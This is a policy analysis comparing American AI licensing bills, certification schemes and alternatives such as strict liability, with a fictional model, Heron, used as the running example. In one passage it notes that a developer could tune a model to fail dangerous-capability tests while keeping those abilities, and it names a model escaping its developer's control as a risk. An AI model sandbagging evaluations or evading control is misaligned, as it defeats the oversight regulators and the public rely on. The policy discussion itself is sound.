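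The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, went much further in a 2024 model bill. The bill would create a federal agency to issue separate permits for AI hardware, training, holding model weights and deployment. Each new model or substantial change would need its own permits, with a fast track for some uses. Officials would score every application, randomly chosen judges would take part in the decision, and refused applicants could appeal. The agency could not issue permits for the most dangerous class of systems, but the bill left it to set the threshold for that class.

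ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and a second kind would cover each application built on a licensed model. The third would apply to any cloud provider or data centre that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which is a surprisingly low figure:

- 10^17 operations per second ÷ 10^15 operations per second for one Nvidia H100 at its peak ≈ 100 chips

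A site with 100 chips running at 40% of their peak rate would take about eight years to perform 10^25 operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not realistically train a licensed model alone. Covering them makes sense if the aim is to catch a developer who spreads a training run over many rented sites, because licence holders would have to check who their customers are. But it would also put many ordinary businesses under a regulator meant for developers of the most advanced AI.

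### One design from start to finish

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a single process that runs from planning a model to its use by customers. It adapts the type certification of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the regulator approves an aircraft design before airlines may fly it. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which requirements the design must meet and how to test each one. The manufacturer then has to show that the design meets them, and the FAA has to agree.

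A model would enter the process when its developer planned to train it using more than some large amount of computation. If the fictional Heron were over that threshold, Larkfield would first need a Training Authorization to start training. Its application would describe the model, give a timetable for the run and estimate how Heron's abilities would develop along the way. The regulator would also verify that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. An aircraft maker can build a prototype without this kind of permission, but an AI model can be copied and stolen before it is finished.

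While Heron trained, the regulator would monitor the run and list the requirements for its release in a document called the Certification Basis. Larkfield, meanwhile, would plan a set of experiments to meet each requirement. One requirement might be that Heron must not get a novice past the difficult steps of making a pathogen. To test this, Larkfield might give one group of novices Heron and another group only a search engine, then compare how far they got.

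*Certified Safe* also recommends that regulators consider estimating a model's abilities from copies saved partway through training. If Larkfield had predicted that a half-trained Heron would fail a set of virology problems, but the model solved most of them, the regulator would learn in time to stop the run that the forecasts were unreliable.

After training, Larkfield would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results against the list. If Heron met every requirement, it would receive a deployment card and instructions for continued safety. The card sets the conditions for legal use, and the instructions cover monitoring and security after release. If Heron failed any requirement, Larkfield could not lawfully deploy it.

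The proposal describes how it could go wrong. A developer might use an unapproved model internally, which the regulator would struggle to detect. The compute threshold might not separate dangerous models from safe ones, and Jared Kaplan's figures on recent Claude models have since made that problem look worse. The process might also burden companies enough to harm American innovation.

The two remaining difficulties seem the most serious, because the scheme depends on solving them. Somebody has to write a complete list of requirements for a safe release and design experiments that reliably test each one. The FAA can do this for aircraft partly because investigators have spent a century finding out why aircraft crash. An AI regulator would have far less evidence, so its first Certification Basis would probably leave out a critical fault.

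*Certified Safe* supports the comparison by reporting only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft, including the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. Certification has accompanied a very good safety record, but it did not catch a dangerous interaction between new software and the people using it, which is the kind of fault an AI regulator would most need to find.

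*Certified Safe* also recounts the history of drug approval, which shows why the deadline for a decision matters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but the drug could go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within 60 days. In 1962 Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required clinical trials. A short deadline for AI licences would let a model through when the regulator is understaffed, while having no deadline would let officials block a model by not replying.

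### The bills of autumn 2026

The same question, what happens if officials do nothing, separates the bills that members of Congress put forward in the autumn of 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) therefore calls it a full licensing regime. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system and rely on independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess developers and their models. Schiff argued in October that voluntary restraint is hard to sustain because companies that take care risk falling behind those that don't (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

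A licence for release alone would not have covered the unreleased research model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI Act would require AI models to meet government standards, even if a company uses them only internally. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. On that description, the bill creates a veto rather than a licence, because a developer whose model met the standards could go ahead unless the Secretary stepped in.

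The draft also has a clause that would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this clause as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No other bill from the same season would give officials such direct control over the speed of research.

The bill's main weakness is the delay. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until September 2028. Until then, the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency power, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) limits to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

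The FRONTIER Act would require licences for auditors but not for models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. Under that version, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verification organisation. Smaller developers that had spent at least $1 billion would have to undergo a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department, which would keep a public list.

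Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this approach because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon went out of date. The bill does contain a general standard, however, which requires the verification organisation to judge whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model with a real chance of causing mass deaths could therefore pass if its expected benefits were large.

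The July version would give the Commerce Secretary a better emergency power than the AI Kill Switch Act would. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an impending catastrophe, without waiting for an incident. A verification organisation that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day.

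Trahan has since revised the bill to let states keep stronger laws. The July version would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revision would also require developers to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It still contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Obernolte had not signed on to it by early December.

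A draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published on October 16, would require the government to get permission to halt a model, instead of requiring the developer to get a licence. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 sets. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

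Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the outside evaluators, and that the evaluators could certify themselves. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft doesn't also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. That omission may matter less than it seems, since the government's whole case would be about that harm. The bigger problem is the time a court needs, because a model that was helping somebody prepare an attack could go on helping until the judge ruled.

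Anthropic replied that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a stricter outline on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes risk assessments before training, evaluators inside companies and government authority to block models found unsafe. It also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The leaked draft is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic supported by December.

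### A pause, a ban and a charter

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. For most advanced models, the pause would end in something close to licensing. The two lawmakers announced their plan on September 3, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported the unveiling of the legislation on September 23.

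Superintelligence would stay banned permanently. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent systems and the removal of dangerous capabilities from others. MeriTalk reports that a company that broke the ban could lose its charter and have to dissolve, and that individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison.

According to its summary, the bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Frontier models already solve complex problems expertly, so an official could argue that some products on sale in December 2026 meet this definition and have to be destroyed. The sponsors may intend that, but a company could not tell from this wording which research would be illegal. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require the weights to be preserved.

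Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as their high-risk systems. Under the framework she released on October 1, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. The companies' charters would come up for renewal every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would separately have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities. Many of the charter's conditions, such as a union representative on the board and a ban on owning a search engine, have little to do with lethal harm. The framework does not define an "AI company".

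The table compares the designs, along with the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June.

| Design | What needs permission | Who decides | On what evidence | Timing and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Developing advanced or high-risk models | Independent oversight body | The company's risk management and testing programmes | No deadline given |
| Center for AI Policy bill (2024) | Hardware, training, holding weights and deployment | New agency and judges | Scored applications | Fast track for some uses; appeal after a refusal |
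| *Certified Safe* | Training, then deployment | Federal regulator | Experiments agreed during training | No deployment until the model meets every requirement |
| ControlAI | Training, large computing sites and applications | Independent commission | Risk plans, shutdown procedures and customer checks | Automatic approval for applications much like licensed ones |
| National AI Charter Act (framework) | The company, and each high-risk system | Congress or a new authority | Company structure; government tests of systems | Renewal every ten years |
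| MONITOR Act | Release | Commerce Department regulator | Independent verification | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No licence, but models must meet federal standards | Commerce Department | Tests by government staff inside the company | The Secretary can block a model; most rules start after 18 months |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Working as a verification organisation | Commerce Department | For an order against a model, a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days |
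| Anthropic's draft (October) | Halting a model, for which the government needs a court order | Federal judge | The government's proof of imminent risk | The model can run until the judge rules |
| Sanders–Casar bill | All advanced development | New cabinet-level agency | Rules that the agency has yet to write | Pause until the rules exist; permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing, formally | The developer chooses whether to take part | Government access to the model | Up to 30 days; no stated penalty for declining |

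None of the bills was law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Trahan had published a summary of the revision but no bill text by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models and companies challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that they still disagreed about who should test the models.

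Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if everyone voted, the Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

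### Does the United States already license models?

On paper, the Trump administration has ruled out licensing. The executive order of June 2 gave federal agencies 60 days to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

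Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The company had told officials about the partners' participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everybody that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day.

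*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that steps like these amount to licensing without a law. It says the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the Lawfare article that uses the same description, so the two should count as one person's view. Others with different politics see something similar. Londoño, at the libertarian Cato Institute, also wrote of licensing in disguise, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

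The launch of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for Conner's view. OpenAI had a model ready and wanted to release it, but waited at the government's request until officials agreed. It knew that a competitor had just lost two products overnight, and a company in that position might reasonably treat a request as an order.

Other facts fit the description less well. OpenAI could have launched on June 26 without breaking any law. To stop the launch, officials would have needed another power, such as the export controls whose use against a hosted model was already legally doubtful. Approval doesn't seem to protect a company either, since the government had reportedly approved Fable 5's release three days before it acted against the model. Officials did delay the launch of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks, but that one case doesn't establish that every frontier developer now needs their consent.

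The timing also makes it less clear that the framework itself created a licensing system. The 60-day period for defining covered models ended on August 1, more than three weeks after GPT-5.6 reached the public, and officials had asked for the delay before they finished the rules. This suggests that their influence came from the threat of another Fable 5 order and would remain even if the framework turned out to be entirely voluntary.

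The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, so nobody outside can check. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Since then the administration has also moved towards voluntary commitments. The accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September relies largely on internal and external auditors, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

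Informal clearance is probably a more accurate name than licensing, because an applicant for a licence can read the requirements and challenge a refusal in court, while OpenAI had no published standard to meet in June and no formal decision to appeal. The MONITOR Act would make such requests a legal requirement. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead limit the informal power by making the bill's own emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have prevented the Fable 5 order, because the Commerce Department justified it by the danger of use by foreign military intelligence.

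## Is licensing a good idea?

The MONITOR Act would make government approval a legal condition of releasing an advanced model. The case for such a rule rests on three premises:

- Some harms are irreversible, so a recall or a court award would come too late.
- Developers know far more about their models than the public does, and they would bear only part of the cost of a disaster.
- Few companies would need a licence, so most businesses would notice no difference.

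If all three hold, it makes sense for officials to check a model before its developer does something irreversible with it, such as publishing the weights. But the argument also assumes that officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, which is the assumption critics of licensing doubt most.

### How well the premises hold up

Deaths and the release of a model's weights are both irreversible, but people disagree about how much AI adds to the chance of mass death. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay from late 2023 by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, discusses a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. The Stanford group found much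 the same pointers on Wikipedia. They compared the alarm with that of 2010, when many people feared that amateurs would soon engineer viruses at home, but most of the amateurs turned out to be learning the basics.

That was a good reason for caution in 2023, but it is weaker now because models are much more capable and can help someone whose experiment has failed, which an encyclopedia cannot do. Guha and colleagues suggest that controls on laboratories and raw materials might work better than controls on models. These would be worth having anyway, but they would not stop a cyberattack on a hospital.

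Winter and Bullock (2026) raise a different doubt in *Radical Optionality*. They accept that even a small chance of an unlimited loss could in theory justify precautions. But they argue that slowing AI in democracies may not reduce that chance, because authoritarian states would carry on, and a powerful AI system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. This is a serious argument against a long halt, but a much weaker one against a check that takes a few weeks.

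The premise about knowledge and cost holds up better. Governments often license activities that customers cannot judge for themselves, such as surgery. The gap between what a disaster costs and what a developer would pay is also easy to illustrate. Suppose that misuse of a model killed 10,000 people, and count each death as a loss of $10 million, which is close to the values US agencies use when they weigh safety rules:

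- 10,000 deaths × $10 million = $100 billion

A company worth $20 billion could pay no more than that in damages before it went bankrupt. Its owners would lose the same amount whether a disaster killed 2,000 people or 10,000, so they would have too little reason to pay for preventing the worst outcomes. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, but a model may have abilities that even its developers have not discovered and so could not disclose in a license application.

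Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have covered about five companies. Guha and colleagues expected the number covered by any such rule to grow as training methods improved. In 2023 Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models, so a rule that covered 1% of them would have produced 1,200 applications. An authority could keep the list short by raising its threshold, but it would lose track of older models that are still dangerous.

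### Measuring what a licence certifies

An authority can crash-test a car because it knows roughly how cars collide. Guha and colleagues, borrowing a term from other researchers, call general-purpose models "taskless". Nobody designs these models for one use, and people keep finding new uses after release, so it is hard to write a test that resembles real conditions.

Test results would go out of date as users found better prompts and connected the model to new tools. A developer could tune a model to fail a test of dangerous abilities while keeping the abilities. High scores can mislead too, because a model's training data may have included the test questions. Developers update released models constantly, so the authority would have to decide which updates need a new application.

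The Stanford group have similar doubts about registration, although one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had proposed a national registry with Gillian Hadfield a few months earlier. Compute thresholds may miss dangerous models, and somebody has to check the entries. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database. In one sample, almost 55% of trials had broken the reporting rules, even though late reports could bring fines of thousands of dollars a day. Officials had avoided punishing anyone. New York's daily fine for unregistered AI developers could also go unenforced, although the state has far fewer companies to watch.

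Guha and colleagues do see uses for a registry. It gives each model a fixed identity, so officials can tell whether ten incident reports concern one model or ten. It could also require developers to register safety tests before running them, as medical researchers do with trials, making it harder to publish only the good results. There is some evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. But a burdensome registry would backfire if it drove away independent researchers, whose work on open models supplies much of what the public knows.

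Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence need not certify that a model is safe in general. An authority can test whether a model enables novices to complete the difficult steps of making a pathogen, even if it cannot list every use of the model. The authority can also check things other than the model's abilities, such as whether one stolen password would expose the weights.

The FDA already works in this narrower way, authorising each AI medical device for a stated use. It has also begun to let a device's first approval cover updates that the maker describes in advance, but the maker can't use this route to extend the device to a new group of patients. An AI authority could likewise approve security patches in advance and require a new application when a developer connects its model to laboratory equipment.

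The measurement problem therefore makes a licence that promises general safety almost unworkable. It is much less serious for a licence that certifies security and requires tests for a few named dangers, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that the model is harmless.

### Protection for large companies

Licences can keep competitors out. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 drugs and biological products approved by the FDA between 2009 and 2018, which estimated that the median cost of bringing a product to market was $985 million. They also cite research linking political spending by doctors' groups to stricter licensing of health occupations. If only the richest AI companies could afford approval, they would face less competition and have more influence over the rules.

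The drug figure overstates the cost of licensing because it covers all research and development, some of which companies would pay for without a regulator. For AI, the cost of applying should be compared with the cost of building the system. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so a $5 million application would add less than 4%. That expense would ruin a university research group, so the threshold for requiring a license matters more than the fee.

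But exempting small companies leaves a gap. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed to license only dominant platforms. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company does not need market power to release a transformative model.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also expects pressure from outside the technology industry. Technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out their rivals, but lawyers, doctors, educators and media companies could lose work to AI. A central regulator would give them a single place to lobby for limits, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with their own. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing the regulator to consider only mass-casualty dangers, so that it could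 not make rules to protect professional incomes.

Evidence from licensed occupations is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the occupations it covers. Studies of health occupations that had been open to anyone found that licensing improved the service. This suggests that licensing does the most good where incompetence can kill people, which is true of only a few AI models.

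### The cost of delay

Drug approval shows how long a regulator can take. According to Guha and colleagues, the FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 a standard application took 10.1 months, but researchers found that some of the reduction may have come from relying on less evidence.

Even a ten-month review would be far too slow for AI. If one had begun for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would have ended in February 2027, eight months after Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Reviews could also delay repairs, leaving users able to exploit a known jailbreak while officials considered the patch.

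In the most striking example of harm from delay, Winter and Bullock write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented if regulation hadn't made it so expensive. Ball adds that "every month matters" in the rivalry with China. Yet Winter and Bullock also point out that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. Their example shows that strict rules can lead to deaths, but it doesn't show which AI models are more like nuclear power stations and which are more like nuclear weapons.

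Suppose that a new model would save 500 lives a month by speeding up medical research, and that a review takes three months. The delay costs 1,500 lives. Now suppose that the review also removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster:

- If the disaster would kill 1 million people, the review saves 1,000 lives on average, fewer than the delay costs.
- If it would kill 10 million, the review saves 10,000 lives on average, and the delay is easily worth it.

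Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to settle the question. An authority can still improve the trade-off by letting vetted hospitals and laboratories use the model during the review. These institutions would provide much of the medical benefit, while most potential attackers would still have to wait. That makes a staged release much easier to defend than an FDA-style ban until approval. Whether rivals abroad would use the time to catch up depends partly on how far the rules could apply to foreign developers.

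### Political misuse

People who otherwise disagree about regulation share the fear that officials would use licences to reward friends and punish enemies. Londoño, who opposes pre-approval for AI, argues that the FDA has sometimes imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons and that an AI regulator would probably treat disfavoured companies the same way.

An article from the Center for American Progress, which supports stronger AI rules, says that without public criteria, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. It could also hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The article also describes a real dispute, in which the Defense Department has been fighting in court since February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".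 Winter and Bullock think the government appears to be punishing the company for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation.

Londoño also gives the best reply, which is that informal control is worse. A process set up by Congress requires officials to decide on technical grounds, publish their reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic had few or none of these protections when it lost Fable 5, and had to negotiate in private to get it back.

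A licence would still create more opportunities for abuse. Commerce had to take a visible step to force Fable 5 offline, whereas a licensing official could hurt a company by not acting on its application. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model. Congress should also set a deadline after which the agency must either approve the model or defend its refusal before a judge. It should make licensing the only way to restrict a model, since the government could otherwise approve one and block it the next day with an export-control letter.

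### Limits on speech

A chatbot produces text, and American courts are deeply suspicious of laws that require a government permit before publication. Londoño thinks retaliation is especially likely against a product that people use to express themselves. The Center for American Progress points to President Trump's order against "woke AI" and can easily imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release. In a February 2026 poll by FIRE, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI, and the same share had concerns about government regulation (*Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation*, 2026).

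Two cases show how a court might approach an AI licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state film licensing law. It held that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and must prove there that the law does not protect the film. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government's licensing rules for exporting encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. The panel also relied on the fact that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads or writes billions of model weights for that purpose.

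The government could most easily defend conditions that have nothing to do with opinions. A rule that Larkfield must guard Heron's weights regulates security. A rule that Heron must not help users make nerve agents restricts its output, but applies whatever the user's politics. A rule that Heron must describe the president fairly would be censorship. Congress could forbid conditions like the last one and adopt the *Freedman* timetable for the rest, which would also prevent officials from punishing a company by leaving its application unanswered.

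### Alternatives to a licence

Two fictional disasters help to compare the alternatives. In the accident, Heron misjudges a pressure setting while controlling equipment at a vaccine plant, and a technician dies. In the misuse, a customer persuades Heron to help design a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. In both, Heron and Larkfield are large and capable enough for each scheme to apply.

#### Strict liability

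Strict liability means that a company pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states from July 2026, would apply this rule to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The rule would apply only if the harm included at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

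A single technician's death falls far below the bill's threshold. The bill adds up deaths over twelve months, so the technician's family could use the bill if the developer's models killed 99 other people in the same period. Otherwise the family would rely on existing law, which the bill preserves, and might have to prove negligence or a defect.

The pathogen would clearly qualify. Victims would not have to prove that Larkfield had done anything wrong, and Larkfield could not avoid liability by arguing that Heron had acted unexpectedly or by shifting the cost to the vaccine company in a contract. If Larkfield had published Heron's weights, it would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. But the bill does not require insurance, so Larkfield could still go bankrupt and leave most claims unpaid. Strict liability therefore gives developers a strong reason to prevent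 disasters they could pay for, but too little reason to prevent larger ones.

Ball opposes using liability to police what customers do with models. A phone company does not pay when someone uses its network for fraud, and Ball thinks AI will be as fundamental as the phone network. The comparison fits hosted models badly, because their developers can detect and refuse a request for help with a pathogen, but it fits open-weight models better. Only about half the money awarded in injury cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to compensate victims, but this does not weaken deterrence, since the developer pays the full amount however much reaches them.

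#### Private certification

Ball proposes that a government commission license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary. The private body would audit each certified developer every year, and the developer would be immune from injury lawsuits over what users did with its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body proved too lax, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose immunity. This would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient auditor.

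The technician's family could still sue, because the immunity covers only misuse by customers. The families of those killed by the pathogen might not be able to, because Larkfield's certificate would protect it unless it had been at least grossly negligent. Ball suggests that legislators could weaken or remove the immunity above a certain number of deaths. They should do so for systems that could kill thousands. The scheme also depends on the auditors to prevent the attack, and a reckless developer might never join.

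Of the alternatives to licensing, private verification has advanced furthest in law. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills, one setting out how outside organisations can verify AI systems and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told officials to study a similar system.

Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the non-profit Fathom, says in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that the approach "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law". Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the 2025 paper appeared, so the two are not independent. Albergotti (2026) is more sceptical, writing in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that laws like California's go out of date almost immediately.

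#### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate before they impose heavy rules. Their "radical optionality" starts from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society within ten years.
- Nobody can predict its risks and benefits well.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Competent institutions take years to build.

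They want governments to spend almost without limit on hiring experts, testing models and protecting model weights from theft, while asking little of companies. Developers would report to officials and submit to audits, and the law would protect employees who warned the government of serious dangers. By their account, the proposed Biden-era reporting rule would have required each company to send one email every few months.

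People who want to wait before licensing AI argue mainly that legislators predict technology badly. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Bad rules also tend to stay in force, because changing a law is slow and costly.

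After the accident, officials would receive a report and have staff who understood it. Compensation would depend on existing law. Before the misuse, government testers might well discover that Heron could design a pathogen, but they would have no new power to stop Heron's release. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They would let the government regulate once the need became clear, but that might take a pandemic. They mention a possible solution, a rule that takes effect automatically when a specified event occurs. Congress could pass a licensing law now that applied only after government testers had twice found a dangerous ability named in the law in a frontier model.

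| Approach | A technician dies in an accident | A customer's misuse kills 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Probably no effect, unless officials had tested Heron with plant equipment | Could prevent it if the tests revealed the danger |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Existing law applies unless the year's total reaches 100 deaths | Larkfield pays without proof of fault until its money runs out |
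| Ball's private certification | Family can sue | Audits might prevent it; families may be unable to sue Larkfield |
| Radical optionality | Trained officials investigate; existing law compensates | Officials might see the danger but would need a separate power to act |

Licensing adds little in the accident case, because product and workplace law already handle similar failures. It is more useful in the misuse case, where money cannot repair the harm and the developer could not pay in full. Even then, a licence would depend on the testers that Winter and Bullock want the government to hire first.

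### What Americans told pollsters

Large majorities of Americans favour some check before release, but few polls describe a licence precisely. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they preferred a formal review, "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", before the most advanced models "can be widely released", or "light-touch oversight", in which the government would "step in mainly after problems occur". *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 68% chose the review and 20% chose light-touch oversight.

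In another question, respondents chose between companies being "required to submit" their models for a government safety review and being free to decide. They favored the requirement by 65% to 22%. Neither question covered what would happen if a model failed, so a respondent could have wanted a review without wanting the government to have a veto.

The AI Policy Institute's report on the same survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows how much the answers depended on the choices offered. A temporary ban on building more powerful systems was chosen by 63% when the only alternative was no regulation, but by 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The lowest figure was for national security testing, where the question included a warning about government influence over private companies and slower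 development.

A week later, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% of 1,690 adults surveyed supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". The question did not specify how serious the risk had to be or who would decide that a system posed one.

People also support testing after hearing the case against it. In summer 2025 the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against requiring AI programs to "pass a government test before they can be put into use". Between 59% and 69% found the opposing arguments convincing, yet 79% favoured the test. The programs made decisions about matters such as hiring and bank loans, so the result is only indirect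 evidence about models that could help make weapons.

Polls from the autumn suggest that most people want AI development to slow down but not stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

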